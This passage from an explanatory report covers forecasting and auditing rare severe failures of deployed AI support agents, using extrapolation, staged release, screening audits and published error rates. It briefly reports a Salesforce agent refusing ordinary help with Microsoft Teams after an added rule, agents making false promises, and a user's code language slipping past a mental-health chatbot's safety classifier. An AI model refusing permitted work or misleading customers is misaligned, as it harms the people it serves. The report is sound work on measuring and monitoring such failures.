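| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
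| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The line was clearly better than the baseline, especially for behaviour frequency. But when Jones and colleagues averaged the misaligned answers over groups of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors.

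The forecasts were off by a factor of 47 on average, which is a large error for a company that wants to know whether to expect one lawsuit a year or 50. For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most forecasts were therefore usable, but the method as published gives no error bars to identify the useless ones. Larger test sets improved accuracy. When forecasting from about 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

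The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For a safety decision, it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues used deployment sets of up to 500,000 requests, drawn with repetition from the same 100,000. Going beyond 100,000 therefore adds no new requests, and they note that the test slightly understates the true risk.

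### The cost of measuring p

A service agent can make the same false promise in hundreds of ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence is not very useful. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which any answer containing a key term counted as a failure. They sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests, and 500 when failures were rare. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Using the highest failure probability in the test set as the forecast was off by a factor of three.

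That is a good result, but a tester with 100 answers can only detect failures with a probability of around 1% or more. In the example above, the ten riskiest of 1,000 requests have failure probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in a million. To see about ten failures on each of them, a tester would need about 35 million runs, plus more to identify the ten requests. A plain random test for a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million runs. The forecast therefore saves work only if the tester can estimate the requests' failure probabilities with fewer runs, using token probabilities or importance sampling.

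Too few runs also distort the line. Suppose all 1,000 requests have the same 1% probability of failure and the tester runs each one 100 times. The worst-looking request will probably fail five or six times by chance. A line through the ten highest observed failure rates would slope upward and predict even riskier requests, although none exist. Running those ten requests again would expose the mistake, because most would fail only about 1% of the time.

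### Ten points and a long extrapolation

Schwarzer and Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked out why the forecasts tend to be too high when the line is truly straight. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score. Such a score is sometimes more common and sometimes much rarer, averaging about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with the number of requests. Assigning shares to the ten points differently would remove this bias, but the forecasts would still scatter.

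Even when the tail is perfectly straight, estimates from ten points commonly misstate how fast the score rises by about a third. In the example, the forecast for the worst of a million requests is 6.5%. If the worst test request stays at one in 10,000, the forecast drops to 1.7% when the estimated rise is a third too slow and increases to 16% when it is a third too fast.

Using more than ten points reduces the scatter, but it also brings in more ordinary requests, which may not lie on the same line as the extreme ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on real user prompts by increasing the number of points from 10 to 500. The average error for the length of the model's answer changed as the theory predicts for a straight line, but the error for a measure of how improbable the answer was grew about sixfold.

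A good fit within the test set also gives little reassurance. Zhou tested a related measure rather than this forecast, the tail index of toxicity scores from open-weight models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had estimated each index from the 100 highest scores, ten times as many as the forecast's line uses. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 tail scores from each model.

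Zhou also found that toxicity probabilities falsely appeared heavy-tailed because they pile up just below their limit of 1. They no longer appeared heavy-tailed after a transformation that removes the limit. The score −log(−log p) also has no upper limit, so it should avoid this problem.

### Requests that are missing from the test

The line can only extend a pattern that is present in the test set. For example, one request in a million triggers the expired-voucher fault, and the agent has a 100% probability of failing on such a request. A test of 1,000 random requests has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them, while a million real requests have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The forecast failure probability for the worst of a million requests is still 6.5%, because the other requests contain no evidence of the voucher fault.

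Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can fix this if scores on common requests carry little information about scores on rare ones. They also prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in how risky their worst requests are. A company could therefore find that its test requests closely match its traffic and still get a forecast that is much too low.

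The problem also appears with requests not designed to cause it. Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and defined failure as starting the reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

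This is the clearest published evidence against relying on the method, but the test was harsh. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, less than half as many as Anthropic's smallest test set, and the factors describe each model's worst case. In another experiment with 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, including a similar one for offensive words. For that measure, the average forecast went from too low at 1,000 test prompts to too high at 25,000. The set-up may explain part of that change, since the largest deployment sets repeated prompts from a pool of about 121,000. A company still could not know in advance whether its forecast would be too high or too low.

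Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result. They combined their importance-sampling estimates with extreme value theory and accurately predicted the average and worst-case risk of held-out requests. This supports basing such forecasts on estimated failure probabilities rather than stand-ins such as the chance of generating one fixed sentence.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to be easier to forecast, instead of changing the forecasting method. They train it until a line fitted to results from a small test set predicts its worst scores on a larger one. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks far rarer. Their first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts left the models replying mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error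 about threefold. The training requires access to the model's parameters, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

### Using the forecast for a support agent

None of these tests used a support conversation in which the agent has tools and the customer replies. The ranking of requests by risk is probably the most useful part to apply to support agents. A tester who reads the ten riskiest requests can see where the agent comes closest to a severe failure, even if the line fitted to them gives a badly wrong forecast.

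To calculate p, the company has to define the failure in advance. A forecast for promising a refund the company does not owe, for example, does not cover revealing another customer's address. Each kind of failure needs its own scores and its own line, so the company cannot forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

Refund payments are easier to measure than promises. If the company can see token probabilities, it can stop a test conversation just before the agent decides and read the probability that the agent will call the refund tool. This covers only the last step, so the company also has to estimate how often conversations reach that point, which depends on what the customer writes.

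Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but did not verify this because it would take millions or billions of requests. A company with 1,000 test requests and 50,000 conversations a day would exceed the tested range after 20 days. It would need about 18,000 test requests to keep a year of conversations within that range.

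A company can run the same kind of check on its own agent. If it has measured p for 10,000 requests, it can use 1,000 of them to forecast the worst value among the other 9,000, compare the forecast with the measured value, and repeat this with different random splits. Large errors would be a good reason not to extend the line to a million requests. Small errors would be weaker evidence in favor of extending it, because a kind of request missing from all 10,000 would affect neither the forecast nor the measured value.

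Fixing failures found in a test set can make later forecasts from that set too optimistic. Suppose the company finds the ten riskiest test requests and adds an instruction for each. The risk scores of those ten fall, and a line refitted to the same test set forecasts a much safer agent. But the instructions may not help with similar requests that were not in the test. To find out whether the agent has improved, the company has to draw new requests and score them.

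## What live conversations reveal

A forecast from a small test set cannot account for kinds of requests that the set lacks. Live traffic includes every kind that customers send, in the right proportions. At 50,000 conversations a day, a company collects 3 million in 60 days, as many as the rule of three requires for an upper bound of one in a million. But the company observes these failures only after they have happened to customers, and estimating a rate of one in a million to within 20% takes about 96 severe failures.

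Simulated customers avoid this harm, but they differ from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 simulated conversations with 4,000 real ones about card deliveries at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Customers wrote no more than 50 words in total in 89% of the real conversations, but in only 22% of the simulated ones. Short messages leave an agent more to guess, so tests with wordier simulated customers may miss some misunderstandings. The simulation also used invented tool results, so it could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems. It did identify the best and worst of four versions of the agent, and Nubank uses it to screen new versions before a live test.

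### Staged release

In a staged release, a company first gives a new agent to a small share of its customers and increases the share if nothing goes badly wrong. The table shows a possible plan for a company with 50,000 conversations a day. The last column assumes an agent that fails severely once in 10,000 conversations, 100 times the target rate.

| Stage | Conversations | 95% upper bound if none fails severely | Expected severe failures at 1 in 10,000 |
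| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of customers for a week | 3,500 | 1 in 1,170 | 0.35 |
| 10% for two weeks | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 7 |
| 50% for four weeks | 700,000 | 1 in 234,000 | 70 |
| Everyone for 60 days | 3 million | 1 in a million | 300 |

The early stages protect customers from very bad agents, but they cannot show that an agent is good enough. This agent has only a 30% chance of failing severely during the first stage, but it will almost certainly do so at least once during the second. If the company takes a week to notice a failure and withdraw the agent, about 35 failures happen in that week at full traffic, compared with 3.5 at 10% of traffic.

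This advantage disappears if the company reacts only after a certain number of customers have complained. With a tenth of the traffic, complaints take ten times as long to reach that number, so just as many customers suffer before the company reacts.

The first stage of a live rollout can be very small. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the company opened its agent to 10% of logged-in users in the first week and had fewer than 150 conversations, which staff read by hand. Finding no severe failures in 150 conversations would support an upper bound of 2% on the severe failure rate. A few weeks later, the chief executive told the team it was being too conservative. Ten months after the launch, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week. If someone checked every conversation in one such week and found no severe failures, the upper bound would be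 one in 15,000.

Usually nobody checks every live answer. The UK's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services, before opening it to users of the government's app. The agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot and that the team scored 1,084 answers by hand. If the team had checked all 23,838 answers and found no severe failures, the upper bound on the rate of severe failures would be one in 8,000. If it had found none in the 1,084 answers it scored, the bound would be one in 360. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot arrived. If each asked one question, there could be as many as about 1,550 severe failures under the weaker bound.

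The bound also applies only to customers like those in the stage. People who volunteer for a pilot may write more clearly or be more forgiving than other customers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, avoided this problem by assigning customers at random. Their company, T-Tech, tested several support agents for its referral programme on 10% of eligible traffic each for nine days, then gave the chosen one 45% for eight days. Even with random assignment, a test doesn't cover requests from other seasons, so a shop that tests its agent in September learns little about how it will handle returns of Christmas presents.

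### A two-stage audit

Few companies can afford to have people read every conversation, but many rely heavily on human judgement. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 74% of the agents they studied depended mainly on human evaluation. A common compromise is to let a program screen all conversations and have people read the suspicious ones. The Government Digital Service describes monitoring GOV.UK Chat this way in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

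Suppose the program flags 10,000 of 2 million conversations. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged ones and find four severe failures. They also read 5,000 unflagged ones chosen at random and find none.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 1,990,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Severe failures found | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated severe failures | 20 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound | about 45 | about 1,200 |

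The reviewers read a fifth of the flagged conversations, so the four failures they found suggest 20 among all flagged conversations. For the unflagged ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, which is about 1,200 failures in 1,990,000 conversations. The company's best guess is 20 severe failures overall, or one in 100,000 conversations, but a rate 60 times as high would also be consistent with the audit.

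Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the conversations that the program did not flag. Reading the other 8,000 flagged conversations would replace the estimate of 20 with an exact count, but the unflagged ones could still contain as many as 1,200 failures. If reviewers instead read 8,000 more unflagged conversations and found no failures, that upper bound would drop to about 460. Lowering it to 20 would require about 277,000 reviews without finding a failure, which would take one person more than two years at a minute per review.

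*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The audit measured how often a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and Ash did not point to crisis services. A language model screened 20,000 random conversations and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the rest. They confirmed that the user was at risk in 80, and in three of those Ash had provided no crisis resources.

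Clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing how the program had rated them. Six involved a user at risk, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. A failure rate at the upper bound of 0.50% would still mean 100 failures among the 20,000 conversations.

Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures. The screening program had flagged all six at-risk conversations in the random sample, so its true detection rate is probably at least 54%, and three failures divided by 0.54 is about 5.5. This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the program detects conversations the chatbot handled badly as reliably as those it handled well. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and Ash's safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. If the chatbot and the screening program both miss the meaning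 of such a message, the failure goes unflagged.

Automated checks leave some errors unflagged. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), researchers used a language model to label discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic, and a second program to flag likely mistakes. Reviewers then checked 4,800 unflagged conversations labeled non-toxic and found that four were toxic. That rate suggests about 100 missed toxic conversations among all 122,883 unflagged ones, with a plausible range of 28 to 260.

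### Reading more conversations about risky topics

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of conversations if they focus on topics where errors can do serious harm, such as refunds, medical questions and legal deadlines. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged conversations concern such topics. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would include about 250 of them. The table compares that sample with one of the same size that includes 4,000 conversations on these topics, assuming reviewers find no severe failures in either.

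| Sample | Upper bound for risky topics | Upper bound for other topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 risky, 4,750 other | 1,200 failures | 1,200 failures |
| 4,000 risky, 1,000 other | 75 failures | 5,700 failures |

The second sample gives a much lower bound for risky topics but a higher one for everything else, so it is the better choice only if the company has a reason to worry less about the other topics. For example, a failure might cost $50,000 on a risky topic but at most $500 elsewhere, because the agent can do little damage there. With the second sample, the largest total loss consistent with a clean review would then be under $4 million, down from about $60 million.

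A company that samples this way has to weight the results. Each failure among the 4,000 risky conversations stands for 25 in the full traffic, while each failure among the 1,000 others stands for 1,890. The unweighted figure can mislead. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) deliberately checked more of the translations most likely to be wrong and found major errors in 6.9% of its sample. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

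The topic labels can also be wrong. If a customer asks about opening hours and then mentions a refund, the conversation may end up in the group that reviewers rarely read.

### Complaints

Complaints cost the company nothing to collect and can come from any conversation, but customers can complain only about failures they notice. People tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system more than themselves, according to research described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. In one of Ash's three failures, the user left positive feedback.

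Satisfaction scores do not always reflect large differences in quality. In T-Tech's test, reviewers found errors in 25.9% of the old bot's conversations and 9.3% of the new agent's, but customers rated the old bot slightly higher on average, 4.45 against 4.38. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Customers rated fewer than one in ten of the new agent's conversations.

A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that severe failures are rare. If one in ten customers affected by a severe failure complains, 3 million conversations without a complaint support an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 100,000, rather than the one in a million that would apply if every affected customer complained.

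The bound is even weaker for recent conversations, because many complaints have not yet arrived. A customer who misses a legal deadline because of a chatbot may find out only when a claim fails months later. Even a prompt complaint can take time to reach someone who recognises the fault. In the Air Canada case, an employee admitted the error about three months after the conversation. An agent handling 50,000 conversations a day would have handled another 4.5 million in that time.

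Complaints are more useful for investigating failures than for measuring how often they happen, because each one gives the company a failed conversation to rerun and shows reviewers what to search for.

### What an update does to the evidence

Collecting 3 million conversations takes 60 days, and the agent has to stay the same throughout. If the company changes the agent, the live evidence already collected loses much of its value, just as test results do.

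At Salesforce, correcting one failure of a customer-service agent caused another. After the agent recommended a competitor's product, the team told it not to discuss competitors. The agent then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams, because Microsoft is a competitor. The team replaced the rule with a broader instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. Conversations from before the first change could not have revealed the Teams problem, however many there were.

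Companies now change their agents quickly. Nubank's team needed 212 days for ten versions of its card-delivery agent, but only 22 days for five versions of the successor, which it developed with the help of simulation. It did not release all of these versions to customers. If a company with 50,000 conversations a day released new versions at the same pace, each would handle this many:

| Time between versions | Conversations per version | 95% upper bound if none fails severely |
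| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 days | 220,000 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 21.2 days | 1.06 million | 1 in 354,000 |
| 60 days | 3 million | 1 in a million |

With a new version every 4.4 days, the company could never collect enough live evidence to show that any one version meets the target. It could pool 60 days of traffic from about 14 versions, but the bound would then apply to their average failure rate. That average is some evidence of how carefully the company prepares its updates, but much weaker evidence of how often the next version will fail.

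Waiting 60 days after every change is rarely sensible, because known faults would stay in place for longer. Changes to a single tool are easier to contain than a new language model, because a programmer can check which conversations use the tool, while a new model affects all of them.

Old conversations can still help to test a new version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method from OpenAI in which the new model is given the opening of a real conversation and writes the next reply. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 92% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The method keeps the customers' real wording, but it tests only one reply at a time, and a one-in-a-million failure would still take millions of replies to find.

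### Published failure rates

Most published figures on deployed service agents come from the organisations that run them, and T-Tech's are among the most detailed. Professional reviewers who did not know which agent had written a reply found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). T-Tech had decided in advance to accept up to 5%. After launch, reviewers found errors of any kind in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations, although T-Tech recorded no operational incidents in about five weeks of monitoring.

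A critical error in this sense need not be a severe failure. At 50,000 conversations a day, a rate of 0.7% would mean 350 critical errors daily, and few of them would end in court. The agent could only read customer records, so it could not send money to the wrong person.

| Agent | Published result | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-Tech's referral support | Critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments | The company |
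| GOV.UK Chat | 90% of answers accurate | The public body that built it |
| Fin | "99.9%", next to a claim about hallucinations | The company, in its marketing |
| Canada's tax chatbot, Charlie | 2 of 6 answers accurate | Independent auditors |

The Government Digital Service counts an answer as inaccurate if it falls short of the standards for published guidance, and many inaccurate answers were only incomplete. It also reports that all 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate answer failed. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of such attempts could still succeed.

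Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* gives Fin's figure, which presumably means that 99.9% of answers contain no invented statement. If so, and if the rate applies to whole conversations, about 286 of the 286,000 conversations that the company says Fin resolves each day would contain an invented statement. Elsewhere, the company claims 65% fewer hallucinations than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but does not give the rate.

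Other companies mainly advertise their successes. Salesforce reports a resolution rate of around 85% for its agent, and *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) highlights Nubank's gains in customer satisfaction and self-service. A conversation can count as resolved even if the agent has made a false promise that the customer still believes.

The Canadian result is independent, but it rests on six questions. The chatbot got two right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that other public AI tools got five of the six right. The chatbot's result may also be out of date, because the tax agency announced in October 2025 that its generative-AI chatbot would soon cover more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, according to Canada Revenue Agency's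 *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

No independent party appears to have published a rate of severe failures for any deployed service agent. One obstacle is privacy, which OpenAI says usually prevents AI developers from sharing real conversations with outside researchers. The same is surely true of banks and airlines. Even with access, an auditor who read 5,000 random conversations and found no severe failures could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,700.
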